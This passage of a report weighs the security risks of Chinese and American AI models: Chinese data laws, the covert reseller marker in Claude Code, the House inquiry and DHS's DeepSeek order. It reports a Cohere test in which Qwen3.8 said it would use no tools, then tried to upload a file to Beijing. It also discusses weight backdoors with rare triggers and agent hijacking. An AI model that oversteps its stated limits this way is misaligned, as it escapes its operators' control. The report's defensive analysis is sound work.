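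Other laws are more specific. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give "technical support and assistance" to the police and state security agencies when those agencies protect national security or investigate crimes. Article 35 of the Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to cooperate when the same agencies need data for these purposes. The agencies must first go through "strict approval procedures", but the article does not mention a court. Rules from the same year require makers of network products to report vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within two days of discovering them, so the state can learn about some weaknesses without ordering anyone to create them.

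Lawyers disagree about how far these duties go. In 2018 the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, acting for Huawei, told the US Federal Communications Commission that no Chinese law authorised the government to make equipment manufacturers plant backdoors. The firm relied on the words "in accordance with the law", and on Article 8, which requires intelligence agencies to respect the lawful rights of individuals and organisations. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, replied in 2019 that the wording mattered less than whether anything could stop Chinese officials who ignored it. He thought a company had little chance of resisting determined officials in court.

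The disagreement hardly matters for prompts that DeepSeek stores in China, because even on a narrow reading the state can demand data for a national security investigation. It matters much more for weights, because none of these provisions mentions altering a product. An order to put a backdoor in Qwen would therefore depend on either a broad reading of "assist" or officials willing to disregard the law.

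No Chinese order telling an AI developer to hand over foreign users' prompts or alter its weights has become public. In June 2025, Reuters reported that an unnamed senior American official had accused DeepSeek of sharing user information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus, but the official published no evidence. In April 2025, according to Radio Free Asia, a House committee said that DeepSeek sent American users' data to the Chinese Communist Party through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, a state-owned phone company. That connection makes access easier, but it does not show that anyone in the party read the data.

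The Express Tribune (2025) reported that China's foreign ministry has denied directing companies to collect or store data illegally. The denial does not cover data that Chinese law allows officials to collect. Because Article 7 requires secrecy, a company ordered to collect or store data could not lawfully disclose the order.

Chinese users of American services have a comparable worry. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to hand over data covered by a valid legal order even if they store it abroad. In this case there is also public evidence of government access, from documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 that showed the National Security Agency collecting foreigners' communications from large American internet companies. American companies do have a better chance than Chinese ones of resisting in court. In 2016 Apple openly fought an order to write software that would help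 the FBI unlock an iPhone, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in.

### The hidden marker in Claude Code

On 8 July 2026 China's National Vulnerability Database, which the industry ministry runs, accused Claude Code, a coding agent made by the American company Anthropic, of containing a backdoor. Claude Code runs on a developer's computer, where it can read files and execute commands, and sends prompts to a Claude model on a server. According to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026), the database warned that the program could send users' locations and "identity-related identifiers" to Anthropic without their consent. The warning covered versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196, which Anthropic released between April and late June.

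Outsiders had already taken the program apart. Thereallo (2026), in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, a web developer's analysis of version 2.1.196, describes a function that worked as follows:

1. It checked whether the user had redirected the program from Anthropic's own server to another address. If not, it did nothing.
2. It checked whether the computer's time zone was Shanghai or Urumqi. If so, it wrote the date in the prompt with slashes instead of hyphens.
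3. It compared the address with a concealed list of Chinese companies, AI laboratories and resellers of Claude, and looked for words such as "deepseek" and "zhipu".
4. It used one of four nearly identical apostrophes in the phrase "Today's date is", depending on what it found.

Two date formats and four apostrophe characters give eight combinations, so each request could carry three bits of hidden information. Putting this marker in the prompt made sense because a reseller that forwarded the prompt to Anthropic would forward the marker too. If the other address led to a different company's model, Anthropic would receive nothing.

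Agentpedia's *Claude Code hidden signal explained* reports that the security researcher Adnane Khan found the same behaviour in three versions. Belanger's (2026) *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance* credits Thereallo with exposing it, while The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* credits the Reddit user LegitMichel777.

Anthropic did not dispute the finding. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, called the marker an experiment, launched in March, to catch unauthorised resellers and prevent distillation. The company had a plausible reason to look for them, as its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Shihipar said Anthropic had since built stronger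 protections and had been meaning to remove the marker. Semafor's *Anthropic rolls back China tracking code* (2026) reported its removal on 1 July, a week before the official Chinese warning.

The Chinese database was therefore right that the program secretly sent information about some users, but "locations" exaggerated a check of two time zones. The basis for "identity-related identifiers" is less clear, though the code Thereallo published shows that the program could also put the user's email address in the prompt, undisguised. The database advised people to uninstall the affected versions or upgrade to a newer one, so its warning did not mean that Claude Code was permanently unsafe.

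The marker fits a broad definition of a backdoor because it was hidden and deliberate and appeared only under chosen conditions. But it gave Anthropic no new control over anyone's computer, and Thereallo, who criticised the secrecy, called it "not a malicious feature". Outsiders could find it within three months because it was in the program's code, which they could read, and not in Claude's weights.

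*Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (Chow, 2026) reports Anthropic's reply to the warning that people in China were never authorised to use Claude Code. That does not answer the complaint about secrecy, because the release notes for the first affected version did not mention the check. The check could also flag a customer in London whose requests went through a listed address.

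Claude Code's normal operation posed a greater risk to a Chinese company than the marker did. A coding agent sends source code to a server as it works, which reveals far more than the marker's three bits, and the American government could order Anthropic to hand over any of that code it had stored. Nobody has published evidence that the American government ordered the marker or received its results. Beijing also had political reasons to use a strong word. Constantin (2026) notes in *China and the US now warn against each other's AI* that two House committees were investigating American companies' use of Chinese models that same week.

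### China's warning about relay services

The Chinese government has also warned about the resellers that Anthropic was trying to catch. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its models in mainland China, so many developers there use "relay services", intermediaries that pass prompts to foreign models and return the answers. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports an 8 June notice from the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. The ministry said that some relays had weak security and kept users' data without adequate encryption, so others could steal or buy it. It also warned of unauthorised transfers of data abroad and advised developers to choose authorised platforms.

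Like any host, a relay sees every prompt in plain text and can keep a copy. It can also substitute a cheaper model, which probably explains some of the mismatches that the *KBF* test found.

An American accusation supports part of the ministry's warning. In September Anthropic alleged that Chinese laboratories had bought transcripts of users' conversations from resellers, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a short summary of another outlet's report. Anthropic also alleged that some companies had secretly passed their own customers' requests to Claude. If so, people who thought they were using a Chinese service had their prompts sent to an American company. An insurer that bought cheap access to Claude through an unknown reseller would face the same risks as a developer in Shanghai, even though the model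 was American.

### The breaches of South Korean banks

In autumn 2026, an attacker breached South Korean banks, reportedly using a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This was misuse by a third party. Nothing in the House committees' account suggests that DeepSeek sabotaged the attacker's copy or that a hidden trigger in a bank's own AI let the attacker in.

The breaches fit AISI's findings that DeepSeek V4 Pro rarely refused hacking tasks and was very cheap to use for them. Better network defences might have protected the banks, but banning DeepSeek from their own computers would not have.

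Attackers have also used American models. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code in attacks on about 30 organisations. In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, said that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber were a danger to the country's critical infrastructure because they make it easier to find vulnerabilities and write malware. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) notes that Chen gave no example of an attack, whereas the South Korean case concerns real breaches.

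### Has anyone found a state-ordered backdoor?

As of December 2026, there is no public case of a government ordering a backdoor in a widely used AI model, Chinese or American. The closest cases don't qualify. A company added the Claude Code marker to a program, DeepSeek's transfers to Volcengine were an undisclosed business arrangement, and nobody has shown that R1's weaker code for Tibetan customers was deliberate. The August 2026 review of agent systems found no confirmed backdoor, from any source, in a released model's weights.

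How much this shows depends on how quickly such a backdoor would be discovered, and past cases range from weeks to decades. In 2024 someone hid a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression program used by many Linux systems. An engineer found it about five weeks after its release while investigating why logins were taking half a second longer than usual. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments, and used weakened machines to read customers' messages. People suspected the company for decades, but journalists did not publish the full story until 2020.

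A simple model makes the difference clearer. If a hidden backdoor takes T years to come to light on average, and is equally likely to do so at any moment, the chance that it is still secret after t years is

e^(−t/T)

Chinese open-weight models have been in wide use for about two years. If backdoors took two years on average to discover, one planted at the start would have a 37% chance of still being secret, so the lack of a discovery would be moderately reassuring. If they took 20 years on average, that chance would be 90%, and the lack of a discovery would be very little reassurance.

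A crude backdoor in a model as widely studied as Qwen would probably be found quickly, but one with a rare trigger might stay hidden for a long time, as Crypto AG's did. A government might save it for a war, and a rival intelligence agency that discovered it might stay silent in order to exploit it. With XZ Utils, the engineer could trace the delay to its cause because the source code was readable. Someone who noticed that Qwen had written one strange line of code could not trace the cause in the same way.

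## What companies' records show about their choices

Nobody has shown that a government planted a backdoor in a popular model, and American companies now use Chinese models daily. The most detailed account of their reasons is "Beijing's AI Playbook", a 50-page report. The US House of Representatives' Homeland Security Committee and its select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published it on 20 November 2026.

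### How the House inquiry worked

The committees' chairmen wrote to the home-rental company Airbnb and to Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, in April 2026, and to the food delivery company DoorDash in July. All three were already in the news for using Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had said it was "relying a lot" on Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). Cursor's use of Kimi had become public in March, and DoorDash's co-founder Andy Fang had praised Kimi on X. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) quotes the committees' description of the three cases as "illustrative, not exhaustive". Because the committees picked these companies for their publicity, the cases can't be used to estimate how common Chinese models are.

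The chairmen made eight requests in the letter to Airbnb (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026). They asked for a list of every Chinese model Airbnb used or was trying out, the route customers' data took, and any internal comparison with other models. They also asked whether anyone had checked the weights for backdoors and, if nobody had, for any internal discussion of that decision.

The letter to DoorDash gave the company two weeks to supply seven categories of records, including its security tests, monthly costs and plans for replacing each model. ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test* (2026) points out that the letter was not a subpoena, so DoorDash could have declined. All three companies provided documents and briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee. The committees also reviewed internal evaluation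 records, received classified briefings, consulted AI developers and cybersecurity executives, and held closed roundtables with federal agencies, industry and academics.

The report is also advocacy. Both chairmen are Republicans who want to restrict some uses of Chinese AI, and the headline of their press release (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026) accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. In April, before they had any answers, the chairmen told Airbnb that companies adopting these models were "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state". They cited security tests of DeepSeek's models but none of Qwen, and assumed that Qwen had "identical structural vulnerabilities" because Alibaba is subject to the same Chinese content rules. CAISI's later results for GLM-5.2 showed that this kind of inference is unreliable.

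The report has a classified annex that may contain stronger evidence, but the public can't check, and companies choosing a model can't use it. The factual statements about the three companies are more reliable than the conclusions because they come from the companies' own documents and answers. However, a company under investigation has reason to play down its dependence on Chinese models.

### Why the companies chose Chinese models

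Chesky said in October 2025 that Airbnb used Qwen because it was "fast and cheap". Airbnb runs customised versions of it on American servers. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The summarising work is very similar to the insurer's.

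DoorDash's code reviewer sent simpler jobs to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and harder ones to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to Fortune (2026), Fang said using Kimi gave "better quality" at a "cheaper cost". On DashBench, DoorDash's internal test, the two models together did better and cost less than the existing system, which used two older Claude models. But DoorDash replaced both models at once, so Fable 5 may account for much of the improvement in quality. A comparison with Fable 5 paired with a cheap American model would have better shown what Kimi added.

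Price is only part of the reason for the choice, because a company that wants to alter a model and run it itself needs open weights. The committees found that the best American open-weight model ranked tenth in the latest independent ranking they had seen, behind six Chinese models. Mozilla put the best open model in September three points behind the leading closed model on one index, at 60% of the price. According to an industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August, open weights also let customers control their own data and avoid becoming tied to one provider. Microsoft benefits from that argument because it rents out the computers that run such models.

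The chairmen came to accept much of this. In their letter to DoorDash, they recognised that American companies may choose Chinese open-weight models for their capabilities, lower costs and greater customisation (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). They also wrote that evidence of distillation does not by itself show that a model contains malicious code or compromised weights. In their November report, they recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk parts of critical infrastructure, which would not restrict most of Airbnb's and DoorDash's uses.

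DashBench measured how well models reviewed code and what they cost. An engineering team would naturally test those things, but a model with a backdoor set off by a rare trigger would still pass. The DoorDash letter included separate questions about altered files, odd behaviour, insecure code and data leaks, and a request to explain anything the company had not tested. A company could reasonably answer that it had not looked for backdoors because no available scanner could have shown that a model as large as Kimi had none.

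### What the records leave out

Airbnb and DoorDash had never paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one, so Alibaba and Moonshot would not have appeared in their invoices. The committees concluded that spending figures are a poor measure of how widely companies use Chinese models. They also accepted that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China.

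Bot Mutiny reports that DoorDash had tried out or downloaded models from at least six Chinese developers. It counted 25 families of Chinese models as deployed in a "non-trivial" way, meaning each had cost at least $5,000 to run. That threshold could leave out a lot of use. At GLM-5.2's list price, $5,000 buys about 1.1 billion output tokens, enough for more than two million 500-token summaries, not counting the cost of reading the originals. A small model running on DoorDash's own machines could do much more for the same money.

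The committees also cited a Chinese military tender that required DeepSeek and another project that called for models from four Chinese developers. They noted that major American companies use some of the same model families. This overlap is weak evidence that the companies are at risk. The second project was for a network with no internet connection, and downloading Qwen would not give an army access to Airbnb's copy.

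Other companies have described their choices in public. Fortune reported that the start-up Lindy had switched from Anthropic's tools to DeepSeek's V4 models and that Siemens was experimenting with Chinese AI. CNBC, quoted on Slashdot, also named the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, and noted that American companies are free to use Chinese models even though some government departments have banned them. Such examples overrepresent companies that adopted the models, since a company that tried Qwen and rejected it has little reason to announce it.

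Traffic data covers more companies but has its own bias. *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. If "most" refers to traffic, the Chinese share was between 30% and 60%. Because these shares are measured in tokens, a few heavy users could account for much of the Chinese total. OpenRouter's figures also omit companies such as Airbnb that run their models elsewhere.

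In their April letters, the chairmen cited a different estimate, that Chinese models grew from about 1% of global AI workloads in late 2024 to 30% at the end of 2025. They did not explain how workloads were measured. The figures closely resemble those in a study of OpenRouter traffic by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which found that the share of Chinese open models rose from 1.2% to nearly 30% in some weeks but averaged about 13% over the year. If that study was the source, the 30% figure is a weekly peak on one service rather than a share of global AI workloads.

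### What a careful company does before using one

ComplexDiscovery suggested that companies use the committees' letters as a template for their own checks. Much of what the chairmen asked about is worth checking in American models too. For the insurer, this work involves six steps.

| Step | What it addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the base model | Changes that strangers made after release | Anything the original developer put in |
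| Choose where it runs | Data collection by the developer | Backdoors, slant and vulnerability |
| Load the files safely | Malicious code | Harmful behaviour learned by the weights |
| Restrict network access and tools | Damage from hijacking, backdoors and malicious code | Wrong or slanted answers |
| Scan generated code | Ordinary security flaws and some planted ones | Well-disguised flaws |
| Keep a replacement ready | Loss of access or support | Harm done before the switch |

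The insurer first lists every model it uses, including those inside products it has bought, and asks each vendor for the base model's name, version and developer. For weights it downloads itself, it checks the signature or hash against the developer's release. The list needs a date and someone responsible for it, because a vendor can change models with an ordinary update.

Next, the company decides where to run the model. Its own machines give it the most control. An American cloud provider is often cheaper but can then read the claims. Running the model locally does not guarantee that data stays in-house. ComplexDiscovery warns that other software installed with the model may send usage data to the software's maker, and that a badly configured server can expose prompts regardless of where the model was built.

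Loading the files safely is mostly routine. The insurer picks the safetensors format and first opens the files on an isolated machine. By default, popular loading software does not run scripts supplied with a model, and the insurer should keep that setting. Someone also needs to check the chat template for hidden instructions.

Restricting the network means blocking every outside connection except those the job requires. A test by Cohere, a Canadian company that sells competing models, shows why a company might do this. Cohere asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8 to write a security rule. According to Le Recul's *Qwen a tenté un envoi vers Pékin pendant un test de sécurité* (2026), the model wrote that it would use no tools, then searched the machine and tried to send a test file to a storage server in Beijing, though nothing left the machine.

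Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, quotes Cohere's Nick Frosst as saying that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting". Le Recul found no proof of intent to spy, and the storage address Qwen3.8 tried to upload to did not exist. A model trained on a lot of code for Chinese cloud services might have invented it. The attempt was still dangerous, because somebody else could have registered the address and collected whatever was sent there. Restricting the model to a list of permitted connections would have stopped the upload whether or not it was intentional.

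The same caution applies to tools. A model that only summarises claims needs no email account, passwords or power to approve payments. If the model must take actions, the insurer can give it a separate account with few permissions and require a person to confirm anything expensive. An attacker who hijacks the model, or knows its trigger, can then do only what that account allows.

Programs written by the model need the same checks as programs written by a new employee: automatic scanning, review by a person and an attempt to break in. Booz Allen's testing suggests that scanning alone is not enough, since standard scanners missed flaws that deeper testing found. Summaries are harder to check. The insurer could have a second model from an unrelated developer also summarise the most expensive claims, and have a person review any differences between the two summaries. A secret code planted in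 Qwen should not affect the second model if the two do not share an ancestor.

For the last step, the insurer keeps its prompts, test cases and fine-tuning data in a form that another model can use, and tests a replacement before it needs one. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. The effort of switching therefore depends more on how much software a company has built around a model than on where the model came from.

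None of these steps deals with slant, so a newspaper or school would need to test for it separately.

### What federal contractors have to check

Companies that sell to the US government must also follow FAR 52.204-30, a standard clause in federal contracts. It forbids them, while performing the contract, to provide or use anything that an applicable FASCSA order prohibits. The October order on DeepSeek made this clause important for AI. If the insurer handled claims for a civilian agency, it could not use DeepSeek for that work, but the clause itself would not stop it from using DeepSeek for unrelated private customers.

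The duties begin before the contract does. By submitting a bid, a company represents that it has made a "reasonable inquiry" and will not supply or use anything prohibited, unless it discloses an exception. After winning the contract, it must do the following:

1. Check the government's contracting website, SAM.gov, for new orders at least every three months.
2. Make another reasonable inquiry if a new order could affect its supply chain.
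3. Report any prohibited product it finds within three business days, and describe what it has done about the problem within a further ten.
4. Put nearly all of the same terms into its subcontracts, including those for ordinary commercial products.

A reasonable inquiry is one designed to uncover information that the company already has. The clause expressly does not require an internal or third-party audit. If the insurer's claims software contains a renamed DeepSeek derivative, the insurer must report it if an engineer knows this or the vendor mentioned it in an email. If the insurer has no such information, it can fully comply while still using DeepSeek. This discourages contractors from testing a model's lineage, because a match would give them something to report that they wouldn't have without the test.

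Subcontract terms partly make up for this, because the vendor knows what it built and has to search its own records. But the vendor may have bought the model as a service from another company, which may have bought it from a third. Each can report only what it knows, and a supplier whose product the insurer bought for general office use may never have signed the terms.

Testing the product from outside may not help either. A vendor could divide work as DoorDash did, sending most requests to an American model and a few to a Chinese one. If the software sent a random 5% of requests to the Chinese model, a buyer who tried 20 test prompts would have a 36% chance of never reaching it. If the software sent that model only certain kinds of work, even thousands of test prompts of other kinds would not reach it.

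## What governments decided and the evidence they cited

Most government decisions about Chinese AI are based on where the developer and its servers are located, and few cite any test of how a model behaves. A cabinet secretary's order requires federal contractors to look for DeepSeek in their supply chains. The secretary did not have to prove that DeepSeek had harmed anyone or hidden anything in a model before signing it.

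### How the United States excludes a supplier

FASCSA, the law that Congress passed in 2018 partly because of Kaspersky, set up a Federal Acquisition Security Council. Its members come from 12 agencies and offices, including the National Security Agency, the FBI and NIST. govinfo's *Title 41* gives the text of the statute and eCFR's *Title 41* gives the council's own rules. Together they set out the following procedure:

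1. The council starts an evaluation at the request of a member or an agency head, or because it finds information from anyone else credible.
2. It considers how much access the product has to data and systems, how secure it is, the supplier's ties to a foreign government, and the laws of any country where the supplier operates.
3. It writes a recommendation, which must summarise the risk assessment and explain why less intrusive measures were not reasonably available.
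4. It notifies the supplier in confidence and gives it 30 days to object.
5. The Secretary of Homeland Security decides for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the military and most national security systems, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies.

The supplier can then challenge an order only in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Inside Government Contracts' *Jumping Exclusions* (2019) gives a deadline of 60 days from notification. Under the rules reproduced by FindLaw, the court can consider only the official file, which includes the council's recommendation and the supplier's reply. The government can withhold some of its evidence from the supplier on national security grounds.

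The council broadly defines supply-chain risk as the risk that "any person may sabotage" a product, build hidden functions into it, take data from it or otherwise tamper with it in order to spy on its users or disrupt their work. "Any person" includes Americans, and the word "may" means that officials don't have to show that anyone has done these things.

The statute does not authorise an order "based solely on the fact of foreign ownership". This limit is weak because the council may also consider the laws of the supplier's home country, and an official who objects to a Chinese owner can usually object to Chinese law as well. But the government must still give a reason beyond ownership, and that reason can be examined.

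In September 2025 the Director of National Intelligence issued the first public order under this procedure, excluding Acronis, a Swiss company that sells backup and security software, from the intelligence agencies' systems and contracts. The order did not concern China or AI. According to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025), the agency that runs the government's shared purchasing contracts told suppliers three days later that it would apply the order to them too, so an order written for intelligence agencies can also affect routine government purchases.

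### The order on DeepSeek

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01, which required civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and services immediately, and to remove those they already had or request an exception. The order does not cover national security systems, as one would expect from the statute's division of powers. It does not bind private companies outside their federal work.

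The public learned of the order long after it took effect. The signed copy lists a release date of 24 July 2026, but DHS did not publish it in the Federal Register until 20 October. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026) dates Mullin's letter to 26 June. EconoTimes' *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date* (2026) found no explanation for the difference.

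The delay affected two deadlines. Agencies had to request exceptions "within 60 days of the issuance of this order", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026). Counted from 24 July, that period ended on 22 September, four weeks before publication. CyberScoop described the rule as requiring 60 days' advance notice, which does not match the quoted wording. If DHS notified DeepSeek on 24 July, the company's deadline to go to court was also 22 September.

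DHS gave several kinds of reasons for the order, and most of them concern DeepSeek's own service.

| Ground | What DHS wrote | Does it apply to weights run locally? |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and law | DeepSeek is a private company in China, where the state has broad powers to access companies' infrastructure | Only to what DeepSeek may have done before release |
| Server location | DeepSeek's servers are in China, so prompts may carry sensitive data there | No |
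| Data collection | Creating an account gives DeepSeek personal details, and the service may track users' devices | No |
| App flaws | Outside researchers found "multiple critical vulnerabilities" in the iPhone app | No |
| The model | The models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities" | Yes |

This argument is reasonable when applied to the hosted service. DeepSeek stores prompts in China, and Chinese law lets the security services demand stored data. If a civil servant pasted a draft budget into the app, those services could demand it, whatever tests of the model showed.

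The last row matters most for weights on a government computer, and it has the least support. The order's footnotes cite DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House select committee report and NowSecure's study of the iPhone app, among other sources. The Stochastic Parrot's *DeepSeek Order* (2026), an article by a machine-run news site, reports that the app study is the only research cited for the sentence about malware. The site searched all six pages of the order and found neither the word "weights" nor a reference to either of NIST's evaluations of DeepSeek models. A flaw in an iPhone app is no evidence about weights downloaded from Hugging Face and run on a server without the app.

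The omission is odd because the government had better evidence. CAISI tested the weights and found that agents running on DeepSeek's models were easy to hijack, so its finding applies directly to a local copy. That would have justified keeping DeepSeek away from government email, though not from every use. An agency could also have scanned the files for malware.

DHS may have had more evidence than it published. The notice refers to the council's recommendation and "affiliated evidence", some of which could be classified. But EconoTimes notes that the public order does not report a confirmed breach. Mullin also advised agencies to monitor outbound network traffic until they had removed DeepSeek, a sensible precaution whether or not anyone has found a problem.

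Letting agencies run the weights on machines without internet access would have been an obvious, less intrusive alternative. The statute requires the council to explain why such alternatives would be inadequate, but the council's recommendation is not public. Perhaps the council thought that agencies would fail to keep the machines isolated, or that checking each installation would cost more than banning them all. A ban is also only a small inconvenience for most agencies because so many other models are available, but that argument would support a ban even if DeepSeek's weights were harmless.

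### What the order leaves undefined

Agencies must also remove "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". DHS did not define "implementations". The phrase clearly covers software that sends prompts to DeepSeek's servers. It very probably also covers an American product that runs unaltered DeepSeek weights on American machines, because the vendor built the product with DeepSeek's model.

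The case is harder if a third company trained its own model on R1's outputs, or if a fourth runs an American model with vLLM, a popular program for serving open-weight models. vLLM can use code that DeepSeek published to speed up calculations. That code sends nothing to China, and anyone can read it. On the most literal reading, the phrase even includes an accounting program whose author used a DeepSeek model to help write it.

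These cases carry very different risks. Software that calls DeepSeek's servers exposes data with every use. A model trained on R1's outputs might inherit slant, while vLLM contains no DeepSeek model unless a user loads one. An agency that read the phrase broadly would spend most of its effort on products to which DHS's stated grounds barely apply, but a narrow reading might let it keep a fine-tuned copy of R1 under another name.

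According to EconoTimes and Bot Mutiny, the order bans purchases of products from DeepSeek and its affiliates, but mentions third-party products only in its instruction to remove. Under a literal reading, an agency could buy a third-party product built on DeepSeek and then have to remove it, which DHS presumably did not intend.

Agencies will have trouble finding the products however the order is interpreted. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes third-party implementations as a major tracking challenge. An agency can quickly block DeepSeek's web address, but this won't stop staff from using a renamed derivative that runs on an American cloud and never contacts that address.

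The order names only DeepSeek. According to CyberScoop, American officials have also worried about other Chinese open-weight models, including those of Moonshot and Alibaba. DHS's points about Chinese law apply equally to those companies, so an agency that replaced DeepSeek with Alibaba's Qwen would comply with the order but still face the legal risk DHS described.

### China's reply

The Chinese foreign ministry responded on the day of publication. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, opposed "the overstretching of the concept of national security" and said China would protect its companies' rights (Chan 2026, *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*). DeepSeek itself had not responded to a request for comment, despite the article's headline.

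Mao's criticism has some force against a ban on isolated copies, because DHS published almost no evidence for such a ban. It is much weaker against a ban on the hosted service, because in the remarks that Chan quotes, Mao did not address where DeepSeek keeps prompts or what Chinese law allows officials to do with them.

### Restrictions elsewhere

Other governments had acted against DeepSeek much earlier. Bot Mutiny, citing TechCrunch, mentions an American law of December 2025 that targeted DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' national security systems. The law, the annual defence authorisation act, also required the Pentagon to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind it.

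American states began restricting DeepSeek within weeks of R1's release. According to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025), Texas, New York and Virginia acted by executive decision, while legislators in Georgia and Kansas proposed bills that would also cover other Chinese models on state devices. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Executive Order 46 banning the use of DeepSeek AI* summarises Virginia's reasons.

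| Measure | Scope | Are local copies covered? | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defence law, December 2025 | Intelligence agencies' national security systems; Pentagon systems | Probably at the Pentagon, where the ban covers AI that DeepSeek developed | The developer's identity |
| Virginia, 11 February 2025 | State devices and networks, including use by contractors | Probably, on state devices | Possible Chinese access to data; unencrypted traffic; weakness against jailbreaks |
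| Italy, 30 January 2025 | DeepSeek's processing of data about people in Italy | No | Breaches of European data protection law |
| Taiwan, 31 January 2025 | Government bodies, public schools, state companies and critical infrastructure | Unclear | A Chinese product that sends data abroad and may leak it |
| Australia, 4 February 2025 | All federal government systems and devices | Probably, since the ban covers "products" as well as apps and web services | Data collection and exposure to a foreign government's orders |
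| South Korea, February 2025 | Several ministries' computers; new downloads of the app, suspended until 28 April | Not by the suspension of downloads | Undisclosed transfers of users' data |
| Czechia, 9 July 2025 | State administration, with a warning to operators of critical systems | No, if the copy never contacts DeepSeek's servers | Weak protection of data; Chinese law |

Italy, Taiwan, Australia and Virginia all acted within 22 days of DeepSeek's release of R1 on 20 January 2025. These governments could read DeepSeek's privacy policy and the first outside tests, but careful comparisons of the model with its rivals did not yet exist. CAISI did not publish its evaluation until the end of September. Acting early was defensible because the app was already collecting data from millions of people, but the early bans cannot count as independent findings that the model was unsafe.

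Virginia's order cites studies in which DeepSeek gave in to jailbreaks and failed to block harmful prompts. Those weaknesses are in the weights, so they would remain in a local copy. But jailbreaks mostly matter when a user wants harmful help, and few state employees would use office software for that. Evidence about agent hijacking would have been more relevant to a government office, where a model might read emails from strangers.

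The Czech measure matches the evidence cited for it most closely. The country's cyber security agency, NÚKIB, warned about DeepSeek's products because of how the company handled data and what Chinese law could require of it. The agency then exempted open-source DeepSeek models that run locally without contacting the company's servers. This exemption is consistent with its concerns about data, because an isolated copy sends none to the company. The exemption still has a gap, since it leaves users to deal with the risk of a backdoor, but NÚKIB had published no evidence of a backdoor.

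DeepSeek can fix some of the problems that governments cited. Its app returned to South Korea after the company changed practices that the regulator had objected to, and Italy's order also lists failings that a cooperative company could fix. Its obligations under Chinese law would be harder to escape, because even if it hosted foreign users' data elsewhere, its staff and owners would still be in China.

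The American order could be revised, because the Secretary of Homeland Security must review it within a year and annually afterwards. DHS did not publish a list of changes that would satisfy it. FASCSA allows the council to suggest such changes to a supplier where it considers this practicable, but any suggestions it made to DeepSeek are not public.

### How China and Europe treat foreign models

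China restricts American models mainly by controlling who may offer AI to the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, a provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. If a foreign service breaks Chinese rules, the internet regulator can have other agencies block it. OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict access by not offering their models in mainland China.

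These rules serve political control as well as security. An American model that accurately describes the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square would fail their "core socialist values" test. It would fail because of its measured behaviour, in this case telling the truth about a forbidden subject.

The Chinese rules exempt organisations that use generative AI internally without offering it to the public. These rules would therefore not stop a Shanghai insurer from running Meta's Llama or OpenAI's gpt-oss on its own machines to summarise claims. July's official warning about Claude Code covered only particular versions and did not ban all American models.

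European governments depend on both China and the United States, and European data protection law holds both to the same standard of protection for Europeans' data. The European Commission has never approved China for general data transfers. It has approved the United States three times, but the EU's highest court struck down the first two arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, largely because American surveillance law gave the state too much access to Europeans' data. The third has been in force since 2023, and a lower EU court rejected a challenge to it in September 2025. American providers therefore have an easier legal route than DeepSeek for transferring Europeans' data.

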